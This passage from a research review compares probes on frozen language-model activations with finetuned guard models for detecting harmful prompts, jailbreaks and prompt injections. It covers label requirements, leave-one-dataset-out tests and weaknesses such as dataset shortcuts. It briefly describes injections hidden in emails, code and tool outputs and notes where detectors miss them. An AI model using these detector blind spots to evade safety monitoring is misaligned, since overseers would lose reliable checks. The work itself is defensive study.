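| | Ladder network | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
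| | LoRA | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The linear probe beat LoRA in three of the sixteen comparisons, tied in two and lost in eleven. All its wins and ties were on Qwen2.5, possibly because LoRA worked badly on those models. LoRA scored the same on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, and lower on every task than on Mistral or Gemma. Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts that finetuning will win on data from the training source, so a probe's win there may indicate poor tuning. But Qwen2.5 may also have better features, since its probes did at least as well as the Mistral and Gemma probes on every task.

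LoRA's lead over the linear probe was largest on SummEdits, at 0.05 to 0.30. The ladder network matched LoRA on both Qwen models and came within 0.04 on the other two. As a control, Krishna and colleagues trained networks of about the same size as the ladder networks but without access to the backbone's activations. The control networks scored 0.59 to 0.62 on SummEdits, compared with 0.88 to 0.90 for the ladder networks. The frozen activations therefore contained most of the information needed for the task, but a linear probe often couldn't extract it.

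Comparing probes with LoRA may also slightly understate how well finetuning can perform. Alderete and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which LoRA scored 0.7 to 1.9 points lower than full finetuning on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

Finetuning won more clearly on a small sentence encoder. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* reports a gain of 3.8 to 12.6 accuracy points from finetuning in a nearly matched comparison. Both linear classifiers were trained on the same examples, but finetuning the encoder used an additional 17–22%. Those extra examples probably explain little of a gain that large. The original encoder may have had poor features for detecting harm, in which case the theory would also favour finetuning.

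### When the probe reads a larger model

Cunningham and colleagues also compared the probes on their large model with four smaller models finetuned on the same prompts. Running these models would add about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% to the large model's computation.

Two linear probes on the large model, the running-average probe and the one that reads an appended question, performed better than the 2% model and worse than the 9% model. The mean-pooled probe did worse than even the 0.6% model.

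The running-average probe and the mean-pooled probe were trained in the same way and differed only in how they combined the tokens at test time. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, including ten harmful ones in a row, and the probe gives each harmful token a raw score of +5 and every other token −5. Mean pooling gives a raw score of (10 × 5 − 990 × 5)/1,000 = −4.9, which is a probability of harm below 1%. The running average is

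EMAₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 EMAₜ₋₁,

where sₜ is the probability for token t. It reaches 0.87 after only three harmful tokens.

Better small models could change the ranking. Cunningham and colleagues trained each model on data in proportion to its size, and note that much longer training, or training to imitate a larger model, might favour the small ones. They also used a fixed set of attacks, so the results don't show how the detectors would compare against someone trying to fool them directly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* likewise found probes competitive with finetuned classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks.

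McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with smaller finetuned models on a different task, detecting high-stakes conversations. They used GPT-4o to generate about 8,000 training examples in four languages, then tested on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts and conversations in which a model uses software tools. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

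The main probe used attention pooling on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. The finetuned classifiers were four models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, each with a new linear head in place of its output layer and all its weights trained, so the theory's argument about random heads applies directly to them.

The probe had a higher average AUROC than both finetuned 1B models and the finetuned Gemma-3-12B, but a lower one than the finetuned Llama-3.1-8B. If the large model's activations are already available, the probe needs about a millionth of the 8B model's computation. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier, prompted or finetuned.

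The win over Gemma-3-12B is weak evidence for freezing a backbone, because hyperparameter tuning had a large effect on that model. Combining gradients from 4 small batches per update instead of 128 raised its AUROC on the development data for ToolACE, the tool-use dataset, from below 0.7 to about 0.9. McKenzie and colleagues used the better setting but didn't search exhaustively.

The results also varied by dataset. Two datasets were not used in development, so they are the cleanest tests of generalisation. On Aya Redteaming, a collection of harmful prompts in several languages, the probes beat every other classifier except a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that it is unclear which of these prompts count as high-stakes and that each language model judges this differently. The two best classifiers used the same 70B model, so the probe may have done well there because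 of its underlying model. On the other dataset, Mental Health, the probes did worse than almost every other classifier, and the researchers could not explain why.

They did not finetune the 70B model because of technical limitations, but an appendix allows a closer match. It reports attention probes on two smaller backbones, with the following average AUROCs across the six test datasets:

| Backbone of the probe | Average AUROC |
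|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.913 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 |

Since the finetuned Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than the 70B probe, it must have beaten the probe on the same 8B model by about 0.03 or more. The 8B probe was at a disadvantage because the researchers tried only every fifth layer, and the finetuned models varied a lot between runs. The exact size of the gap is also uncertain because the paper's figures are sometimes inconsistent. For example, it gives the prompted Llama-3.1-8B an average AUROC of both 0.877 and 0.916.

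Still, finetuning outperforms probing in the best available estimate, even though the head started from random weights and the test data came from new sources. A larger backbone raised the probe's score by about 0.03, enough to beat some smaller finetuned models but not the best one.

### When the labels differ

Guard models are natural opponents for a probe, but each learned from its own mixture of data. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, matched the backbones but not the labels. Their classifier, SIREN, reads frozen activations from all the layers of a model:

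1. Average each layer's activations over the tokens.
2. Train a linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. Keep the features with the largest weights, up to a set share of the layer's total weight.
4. Multiply each layer's features by (f − f_min)/(f_max − f_min), where f is that layer's F1 score on validation data and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest scores of any layer.
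5. Join the remaining features and train an MLP on them.

On Qwen3-4B, this adds about 14 million trainable weights. Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models built on the same four backbones. The table gives the average F1 on seven safety benchmarks.

| Backbone | SIREN | Guard model | SIREN's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 | 15.0 |
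| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 | 9.3 |

SIREN trained on the benchmarks' training data, while the researchers used the guard models as released. SIREN's lead could therefore come from learning each benchmark's labelling rules. On Qwen3-4B, more than half of the lead came from one benchmark, OpenAI Moderation, where SIREN scored 91.2 and the guard 78.3. The guard led by 1.4 points on ToxicChat and 2.3 points on WildGuard.

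Even with this advantage, linear probes on single layers of Qwen3-4B averaged an F1 of only about 79, more than 4 points below the guard. Combining features from many layers added about 8 points. SIREN's lead therefore depends on a classifier much larger than a linear probe.

Jiao and colleagues also tested SIREN on Think, a benchmark of models' written reasoning that has no training data. SIREN again beat the guards, by an average of 11.2 points on the 8B models. This lead can't come from training on the benchmark, but it could come from SIREN's training mixture or from comparing it with guards that were not built to judge reasoning.

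Training a probe on a benchmark's own labels doesn't guarantee that it wins either. The MLP probe of Khatri and colleagues, trained on BeaverTails, scored an F1 of 82.7 on that dataset, below the guard models WildGuard (84.4) and MD-Judge (86.7). The probe read only the last token in the last layer. Jiao and colleagues found that middle layers gave better probes, so a different design might have closed the gap. As on Aegis 2.0, the guards' scores came from another paper.

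### When the guards learn the same labels

In *ADTGuard* (October 2026), Wei, Yang and colleagues trained guard models on the data that Jiao and colleagues had used only to train SIREN. For each of five benchmarks, they used the same training set to adapt four guards with LoRA and to train a new SIREN on Qwen3-8B. They also built ADTGuard, a classifier with 15.6 million weights that reads frozen activations. It chooses four layers to read for each token and updates its risk estimate as the response continues.

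The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for complete responses. The first two benchmarks come from StreamGuardBench, which contains Qwen3-8B's responses to prompts from two older collections, S-Eval and WildGuard.

| Classifier | StreamGuardBench: S-Eval | StreamGuardBench: WildGuard | Aegis 2.0 | BeaverTails | WildGuard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 92.2 | 78.9 | 84.4 | 87.0 | 71.9 | 82.9 |
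| ADTGuard | 93.7 | 83.9 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 74.8 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, LoRA | 93.4 | 85.9 | 86.5 | 87.2 | 78.9 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, LoRA | 93.4 | 84.6 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 75.6 | 85.7 |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B, LoRA | 92.4 | 84.2 | 83.4 | 86.2 | 74.0 | 84.1 |
| SentGuard-4B, LoRA | 92.5 | 85.5 | 83.1 | 85.9 | 71.1 | 83.6 |

SIREN lost its lead, and all four guards had a higher average. Both Qwen3Guard models, which match its backbone in family and size, beat SIREN on all five benchmarks. The generative version led by 0.2 to 7.0 points, and by 3.5 on average. SIREN still beat SentGuard-4B on three benchmarks and Llama-Guard-4-12B on two.

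Wei and colleagues trained a second SIREN on Qwen3-8B using the seven datasets from SIREN's original recipe. It scored 55.4 on the S-Eval benchmark, while the version trained on S-Eval's own data scored 92.2. Both versions used the same method and backbone, so the 37-point difference came from the training data. That difference is far larger than SIREN's original lead over any guard.

The new comparison is still uneven. Wei and colleagues adapted guards that had already been trained on other safety data. SIREN also processed only the first 512 tokens of each prompt and response, while the guards could process 4,096. The StreamGuardBench responses can be up to 2,048 tokens long, so SIREN may have missed harmful content near the end of some.

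However, SIREN had an advantage in tuning, because Wei and colleagues tried 32 configurations of its MLP but trained each guard for one epoch at a single learning rate. A fully equal comparison would test SIREN against Qwen3-8B itself, finetuned on the same data.

Each result also comes from a single random seed. Alderete and colleagues cite a simulation in which comparisons with one run per method showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three in four real improvements. The 0.2-point gap on BeaverTails is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but chance is less likely to explain the losses to both Qwen3Guard models on all five benchmarks.

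ADTGuard shows that a better classifier can recover much of the loss without changing the backbone. It beat the generative Qwen3Guard on two of the five benchmarks and trailed it by 1.3 points on average. On S-Eval, an MLP of about the same size that scored each token separately reached 87.3, more than 6 points below ADTGuard. ADTGuard had the best score on four of the five benchmarks when one flag at any point in a response was enough to count the whole response as flagged.

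A comparison in which the guard had no extra safety labels gives similar evidence. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) trained classifiers on WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train the seven-billion-parameter guard WildGuard, with frozen activations of Llama-3.2-3B as input. The classifiers combined the activations across the tokens in each layer, then across layers. They tested three ways of doing this: fixed pooling, the simplest; a learned weight for each token and layer; and multi-head self-attention, which lets tokens and layers affect one another's contribution. The table gives F1 scores.

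| Classifier | Added weights | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pooling | 0.003 million | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| Learned weights | 0.1 million | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Self-attention | 35 million | 88.6 | 72.9 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.9 | 70.8 |

The self-attention classifier practically tied with WildGuard on in-distribution data and scored 2.1 points higher on ToxicChat, which neither model was trained on. Its backbone was smaller, but the two backbones came from different families, and Meyoyan and Del Corro tried about 100 configurations per dataset. The lead on ToxicChat is also small enough that a different threshold could change it.

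The three frozen classifiers differed more on new data than on familiar data. Replacing fixed pooling with self-attention raised F1 by 5.7 points on WildGuardMix and 19.6 on ToxicChat. Thresholds can't explain all of the ToxicChat gain, because the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also rose from 0.57 to 0.80. The simplest classifier generalised by far the worst, even though it had the fewest ways to overfit and all three used the same frozen backbone.

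When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained on ToxicChat itself, the self-attention classifier scored 84.5, fixed pooling scored 73.5, and a finetuned T5 model with 780 million weights scored 82.2. Researchers could therefore find that frozen activations beat finetuning by 2.3 points or lose to it by 8.7, depending only on the choice of classifier.

### The contests side by side

The table lists the comparisons roughly from most to least evenly matched. When both methods used the same labels and backbone, a linear or attention probe beat finetuning only in a few of the comparisons on Qwen2.5.

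| Study and contest | Same labels? | Same backbone? | Test data | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues: linear probes v full finetuning of the large model | Yes | Yes | New jailbreaks | Finetuning |
| McKenzie and colleagues: attention probe v finetuned Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Yes | Six new datasets | Finetuning, by about 0.03 AUROC or more |
| Krishna and colleagues: linear probe v LoRA | Yes | Yes | Same source | LoRA in 11 of 16, probe in 3, ties in 2 |
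| *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*: linear classifier on original v finetuned encoder | Nearly; finetuning used 17–22% more | Yes | Same source | Finetuning on all 4 |
| Meyoyan and Del Corro: self-attention classifier v WildGuard | Yes | No; the guard's is larger | Same source, then ToxicChat | Near tie, then the frozen classifier by 2.1 points |
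| Cunningham and colleagues: best linear probes v smaller finetuned models | Yes | No; the probe's is larger | New jailbreaks | Probes over the 2% model, finetuning from the 9% model up |
| McKenzie and colleagues: 70B probe v finetuned 1B–12B models | Yes | No; the probe's is larger | Six new datasets | Probe over three models, finetuned Llama-3.1-8B over the probe |
| Wei and colleagues: SIREN v adapted Qwen3Guard | Yes, but the guard had earlier safety training | Same family and size | Same source | Qwen3Guard on all 5 |
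| Jiao and colleagues: SIREN v released guards | No; only SIREN used all the benchmarks' training sets | Yes | Same source for SIREN | SIREN on average, on all 4 backbones |
| Khatri and colleagues: MLP probe v WildGuard | No | No | Same source for the probe | WildGuard on BeaverTails, probe on Aegis 2.0 |

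## How many labelled examples does each method need?

A developer who has to detect a new kind of harm may have only a few dozen labelled examples, while most of the comparisons so far used thousands. Probes have a reputation for needing fewer labels than finetuning. People often merge this claim with a different one, that probes generalise better however many labels there are. The two come apart if we write a classifier's error with n labels as

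error(n) = E∞ + estimation error(n).

E∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited labels from the training source, and estimation error is the extra error from learning on a limited sample. A probe needs fewer labels than finetuning if its estimation error shrinks faster, and it generalises better if its E∞ on new data is lower. Feature distortion theory is about E∞, because more training examples in the same directions would not repair the distorted features. A probe could therefore outperform finetuning with 50 labels and underperform it with 5,000 without any feature distortion.

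### A worked model of estimation error

Suppose a probe separates harmful from harmless prompts using activations with d dimensions. Within each class, the activations have variance 1 in every direction, and the two class means are 4 apart. The probe averages n examples of each class, uses the difference between the averages as its weight vector w, and sets its threshold halfway between the classes.

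The vector w equals the true difference δ, which has length 4, plus an error with variance 2/n in each direction, since each average contributes 1/n. Measured from the threshold, the score of a harmful prompt averages about δ · δ/2 = 8. The variance of the score is the squared length of w, which is about 16 + 2d/n. The accuracy is therefore about

Φ(8/√(16 + 2d/n)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

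| Examples per class | Accuracy with d = 4,096 | Accuracy with d = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 94% |
| 100 | 79% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 98% |

If all 4,096 numbers in a Llama-3.1-8B activation varied independently, a probe trained on ten examples per class would do little better than guessing, because small errors in thousands of directions add up. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the number of independent directions. Reaching 90% accuracy takes about 360 examples per class with 4,096 directions and 5 with 50.

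Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the variance in direction j is λⱼ, the term 2d/n becomes (2/n) Σ λⱼ², so directions with little variance add little. For example, if 50 directions have variance 1 and the other 4,046 have variance 0.01, the sum is 50.4, so the effective dimension is about 50 and ten examples per class still give 94% accuracy.

This works only if the difference between the classes lies in the strong directions. If it lies in a weak direction, with the means still four standard deviations apart, accuracy is 51% with ten examples per class and only 60% with 1,000. The usual penalty on large weights doesn't help when all directions vary equally, because increasing it moves logistic regression on balanced classes towards the difference of means, which is already the classifier here. A constraint that matches the data does help, such as restricting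 the probe to 50 directions that contain the difference. A probe can therefore learn from tens of examples only if the classes differ along a few strong directions or a suitable constraint limits the probe to a small set of directions that contain the difference.

The model covers only probes. Finetuning can also change the features, which gives it many more ways to fit noise, but it starts from the same pretrained features and may use few of those extra ways. Only experiments can show whether finetuning needs more labels in practice.

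### Probes trained on tens of examples

Language-model activations seem to have a low effective dimension. In *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*, Buckmann and Hill (2024) trained penalised logistic regression on last-layer activations from a compressed Llama 2 7B for 17 sentence-classification tasks. Each activation had 4,096 numbers, but the ten directions with the most variance accounted for 58–79% of the total. The strength of the penalty made little difference to accuracy, and the weakest penalty worked best, so the low effective dimension probably mattered more than the penalty.

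Average accuracy was 69% with ten labelled examples in total, 75% with 30, 80% with 100 and 83% with 400. GPT-4, given no examples, averaged 77%. The tasks closest to harm detection improved slowly. Between ten and 400 examples, accuracy rose from 59% to 72% on hateful tweets and from 58% to 72% on offensive tweets. On clickbait headlines, accuracy was already 86% with ten examples.

Buckmann and Hill added a question about the classification task after each sentence before reading the activations. Without the surrounding text, the ten strongest directions accounted for only 24–50% of the variance. In the two datasets where they varied the wording, prompts with little or no instruction lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points when training sets were small. The question probably moves information about the task into the strong directions, which makes it an easy substitute for labels.

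The number of examples a probe needs also depends on which layer it uses. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on each layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B to detect prompt injections, which are attempts to override a system's instructions. A probe on layer 12 needed 55 examples to match or beat GPT-4o's F1 of 0.92, while a probe on the last layer needed 1,000.

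Sawtell and colleagues trained a layer-12 probe to detect harmful content with only five examples. It had an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for Llama Guard 3 8B. However, all the unsafe prompts came from one dataset and all the safe ones from another, so the probe could have succeeded by telling the datasets apart. Sawtell and colleagues also used the guard models as released, without finetuning them, so the result doesn't show that a probe needs fewer labels than finetuning.

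### Harder examples need far more labels

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that probes on many public safety datasets were already close to their best AUROC with 32 labels. The words alone often reveal the label in such datasets. To make the task harder, Wu and Wei built pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. For instance, they paired a harmful request about which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes with a harmless one about stage money.

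The experiments covered 20 base models, with probes trained on between 32 and a million labels. The probe followed the design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which reads every layer at every token. The table gives the number of labels that two Qwen2.5 models needed to reach an AUROC of 0.80 or 0.90.

| Task | 7B: 0.80 | 7B: 0.90 | 72B: 0.80 | 72B: 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless request | 96 | 920 | 32 or fewer | 120 |
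| The same requests inside injected documents | 250 | 8,200 | 34 | 1,300 |
| The same requests inside jailbreaks | 5,000 | Not reached | 540 | 20,000 |
| Whether content breaks a given policy clause | 2,600 | 220,000 | 1,100 | 88,000 |

On the 7B model, reaching an AUROC of 0.80 took about fifty times as many labels with the jailbreaks, although the underlying requests were equally harmful. Label counts from plainly worded prompts are therefore a poor estimate of how many labels a detector of disguised requests will need. Natural traffic may be easier to classify than these pairs, since harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in more than a few words.

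Wu and Wei fitted a formula to the learning curves. With D labels and a model of N billion parameters, the error (1 − AUROC) is about

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B/(B + D√N).

E(N) is the lowest error the model can reach, and B depends on the task and the model family. The error starts at 0.5, which is chance, and falls towards E(N), so the second term is the estimation error. Since D appears only in D√N, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to cover the same share of the distance from 0.5 to E(N). On Qwen2.5, B was about 19 times as high for jailbreaks (2,135) as for plain requests (112). The formula was typically off by 0.025 to 0.045 AUROC on these models, which is accurate enough for rough planning.

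Larger models needed fewer labels. The worked model would predict that they need more if all directions varied equally, because larger models usually have more numbers per activation. The result suggests that larger models represent these distinctions more clearly or in fewer directions.

More flexible probes need more labels. Wu and Wei compared the all-layer probe with a linear probe on the last token of one layer, using each to classify factual statements as true or false. On Qwen2.5-72B with 32 labels, the single-layer probe's AUROC was 0.28 higher. On the 32B model, the all-layer probe overtook the single-layer probe at about 9,100 labels. On the 7B model, learning how much weight to give each token lowered AUROC by 0.057 with 100 labels and raised it by 0.040 with 10,000.

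Adding a hidden layer to the last-token probe barely changed AUROC, even with a million labels. Reading more tokens and layers did help on this task, but only with enough labels. The larger frozen classifiers that came close to finetuning in earlier comparisons may therefore be a bad choice for a developer with 50 examples.

### Where finetuning overtakes the probe

Wu and Wei did not finetune any models, so their curves can't show how many examples finetuning needs to overtake a probe. The clearest evidence of such a crossover comes from image recognition. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compares the two methods using a pretrained network and subsets of several image datasets. With 47 to 800 examples in total, logistic regression on frozen features was at least as accurate as finetuning. Finetuning was more accurate on larger subsets, and on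 the full datasets it was more accurate in 179 of 192 combinations of network and dataset.

The number of examples per class doesn't reliably predict when finetuning overtakes probing. Finetuning was substantially better even on the smallest full dataset, which had 102 kinds of flower and 20 training images of each. The test images came from the same datasets as the training images, so these results concern how many labels each method needs, not how well it generalises to new sources.

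McKenzie and colleagues published the closest learning curves for safety labels, training probes and finetuning models on increasing amounts of their synthetic high-stakes data. The probes learned about as efficiently as a finetuned Llama-3.2-1B and more efficiently than a finetuned Llama-3.1-8B. Probes that average the activations worked best on small training sets, while attention probes needed more data to reach their best performance.

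The probes in these curves used activations from a 70B model, so a better backbone could explain why they needed fewer labels. The curves also show AUROC on datasets unlike the training data, so a probe could lead because its estimation error is smaller or because its E∞ on new data is lower. Telling these two apart would require curves for data like the training set.

With the full training set of about 8,000 examples, the finetuned Llama-3.1-8B had a higher average AUROC than the 70B probe. If the probe leads with few labels, the two learning curves should cross somewhere below 8,000 examples. This estimate is rough because McKenzie and colleagues used different batch and epoch settings for the learning curves. A probe on the same 8B model did worse than the 70B probe, so any crossing would probably come at fewer examples if both methods used the 8B model.

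No learning curve published in 2025 or 2026 seems to compare probing and finetuning on the same backbone with the same safety labels. Finetuning beat linear probes in Cunningham and colleagues' matched comparison, which used about 70,000 training prompts. Estimation error should be small with that many labels, so the result suggests that finetuning had the lower E∞ on that task.

### Finetuning with few labels

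Finetuning can also work with few examples if the developer limits what it changes and reuses older data. *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Balashankar, Ma and colleagues, 2023) studies how to adapt a classifier to a new safety rule with only five examples. The researchers finetuned PaLM, a language model with 62 billion parameters, on four rules and then adapted it to a fifth. They repeated this for each of five rules on two tasks, detecting toxic comments and judging whether actions are morally acceptable.

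One of their methods was prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short series of vectors placed before the input, about 50,000 numbers in total. Unlike probing, this changes the model's activations. The table averages the results over the five rules.

| Training for the new rule | Toxicity: AUROC | Moral judgement: F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 22.9 |
| Full finetuning, 5 examples | 0.72 | 23.4 |
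| Prompt tuning, 5 examples | 0.77 | 23.4 |
| LoRA, 5 examples | 0.79 | 25.4 |
| Full finetuning, 5 examples and 100 similar ones | 0.82 | 31.5 |
| Prompt tuning, 5 examples and 100 similar ones | 0.89 | 37.4 |

Full finetuning barely improved with five examples alone. The largest gains came from adding 100 examples from the older rules, chosen because they shared many words with the five new examples. When the 100 examples were chosen at random instead, prompt tuning reached an F1 of only 24.2 on moral judgement, so similarity mattered more than quantity.

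Prompt tuning beat full finetuning on every rule when both used the same 105 examples. Alderete and colleagues found no such advantage for LoRA when they trained on 29,095 prompts. Training fewer weights may therefore help mainly when estimation error is large. The 105-example experiment did not include a probe, and its starting model had already learned from the full training data for the other four rules. A probe on that model's activations might have done equally well.

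Training a model on richer targets, such as written reasoning as well as a verdict, is another way to get more from each example. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) finetuned guard models to write out their reasoning before a verdict, using random subsets of 500 to 5,000 examples. With 5,000 examples, the average F1 matched that of a model trained on the full dataset. Each model made the same number of passes through its data, so models with smaller subsets also got fewer updates. Their lower scores may reflect too little training as well as too few labels.

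With only a handful of labels, resetting a released guard model's threshold may be enough. Sadhu and colleagues did this with ten labelled pairs.

### When labels are cheap

Language models can now write and label training examples in bulk, which removes much of the shortage of labelled data. McKenzie and colleagues generated their whole training set in about three hours, and Wu and Wei used Claude to help build a set of over a million harmful and harmless requests. With that many labels, a probe's smaller estimation error matters little, and the choice of method depends more on E∞, computation and how well the synthetic data match real use.

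Synthetic examples can also make each label more informative. For example, the edited image pairs in *SafetyPairs* gave linear probes fewer irrelevant differences to learn from.

Real examples can still help when synthetic ones are plentiful. McKenzie and colleagues further trained a probe, already trained on their synthetic data, on samples from the datasets it would monitor. Using 32 samples, half of them high-stakes, improved its AUROC. With more samples, the probe beat a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which had been the strongest baseline. Training on the synthetic data first still helped when 256 real samples were available.

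The finetuned models received none of the extra labelled samples, so the experiment doesn't show that probes adapt with fewer labels than finetuned models do. The probes' improvement also doesn't count as better generalisation to unfamiliar data, because the extra samples came from the same datasets as the test data.

### Labels for testing

Testing a classifier can take more labels than training it. Buckmann and Hill calculate that if a classifier scores 75% on 25 test examples, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 36 percentage points wide. With 250 examples, the interval is still 11 points wide.

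Confirming a low false positive rate can take more labelled examples than training a useful probe. If a detector flags none of 100 randomly chosen harmless prompts, its true false positive rate could still be almost 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 harmless prompts with no false alarms, whether the detector is a probe or a finetuned model. A developer with only 50 labels may be able to train a useful probe but cannot show that its false positive rate is below 1%.

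## Do probes still work on data unlike their training data?

On new datasets, probes usually still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, but far less reliably than on familiar data, and their decision threshold is often wrong. Freezing the backbone prevents training from damaging its features, but the probe can still rely on the wrong features. Finetuned guard models have similar trouble with new data. No leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) experiment seems to have compared a probe with a model finetuned on the same datasets, so the best evidence on which method works better on new data comes from smaller comparisons.

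### How a probe learns the wrong feature

Suppose a backbone computes two features of each prompt. Feature z₁ is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Feature z₂ is 2 for text formatted like a jailbreak template and −2 for text formatted like an office email. If all the harmful training examples are jailbreak templates and all the harmless ones are emails, the probe is trained only on (1, 2) and (−1, −2).

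Many weight vectors separate these two points perfectly. Logistic regression that starts from zero or penalises large weights gives weights in the ratio 1 to 2, because all the training data lie on one line. A harmful request inside an email is the point (1, −2). Its score is proportional to 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, so the probe labels it harmless.

The frozen features in this example are perfect, since z₁ alone always gives the right answer. Kumar and colleagues' proof that probes outperform finetuning on new data doesn't apply here, because there are two features but the training data vary in only one direction.

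### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Public safety data resemble this example because many datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total. They cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and ordinary text. He merged two similar datasets for the LODO tests. Of the resulting 17, six were entirely harmful, five were entirely harmless, and six were mixed.

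In such a collection, always guessing the more common label in a prompt's dataset would be right about 90% of the time, based on the dataset sizes and label proportions that Fomin lists. Activations usually contain enough information to identify that dataset. A linear classifier trained on them identified the dataset correctly for 89% of prompts, compared with about 6% by guessing.

Ordinary cross-validation doesn't penalise this strategy. It splits the pooled prompts into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so the training data includes other prompts from each test prompt's dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation excludes those prompts from training. The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression on activations from four models.

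| Backbone | Cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranked 8.8% of harmful-harmless pairs wrongly, up from 0.4%. In a partial run, Llama-3.3-70B did no better, with a LODO figure of 0.910, despite being almost nine times as large.

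Part of the drop may come from how Fomin pooled the scores. Each left-out dataset has its own probe, and the pooled AUROC compares scores across probes. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, prompts from different datasets can be ranked wrongly even if each probe ranks its left-out dataset well. But some probes also ranked their left-out dataset badly. Within the six mixed datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.994 to 0.655, with the lowest on BIPIA, which hides malicious instructions in emails, code and tables.

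A probe's performance on one new dataset is a poor predictor of its performance on another. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench, although both consist of plainly harmful requests. The choice of backbone also has effects that are hard to foresee. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, probes caught 99% of the injections with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

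Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing can still be too easy if the training data includes a dataset very similar to the one left out. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on the two fell from 71% to 45%.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out which features caused trouble, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and many of these features correspond to recognisable patterns in the text. He trained a probe on them and measured how much of each feature's weight survived when any one dataset was missing:

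rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ),

where wⱼ is the weight of feature j with all the datasets and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset i. One feature that fired much more often on malicious prompts kept only 3% of its weight when a single injection dataset was missing.

Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if it can lose at least half its weight this way. By this definition, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure ranges from 14% with a stricter cutoff to 56% with a looser one.

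These features probably don't explain the fall in performance by themselves. When Fomin removed all 14 of them from the Llama probe, the average AUROC within the mixed datasets fell by only 0.001. Other features seem to carry the same information, and he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

He also tried seven standard remedies, including adversarial training against a classifier that guesses the dataset, several ways of reweighting the examples, and deleting the shortcut features. They changed overall accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset gave the worst result, raising accuracy by 21 points on one set of email injections but lowering it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so some of the directions that identify a dataset also help identify attacks.

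A small neural network, which is a more flexible probe, did no better than logistic regression on the same Llama activations. Its pooled AUROC was 0.841, compared with 0.912 for logistic regression, though its accuracy was less than 2 points lower. Meyoyan and Del Corro found the opposite on ToxicChat, where their largest frozen classifier generalised best. Their classifier could combine information from all tokens and layers, while Fomin's network used one token at one layer.

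### Probes and guards at the same false positive rate

Fomin compared his Llama-3.1-8B probe with two finetuned guards from Meta. Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters and detects attacks on a model's instructions. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters and mainly detects harmful content. For each guard, he set the probe's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the guard did. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught.

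| Attack | Prompt Guard 2, at 0.4% FPR | Probe, at 0.4% FPR | Llama Guard 3, at 3% FPR | Probe, at 3% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 45.8 | 97.4 | 63.9 |
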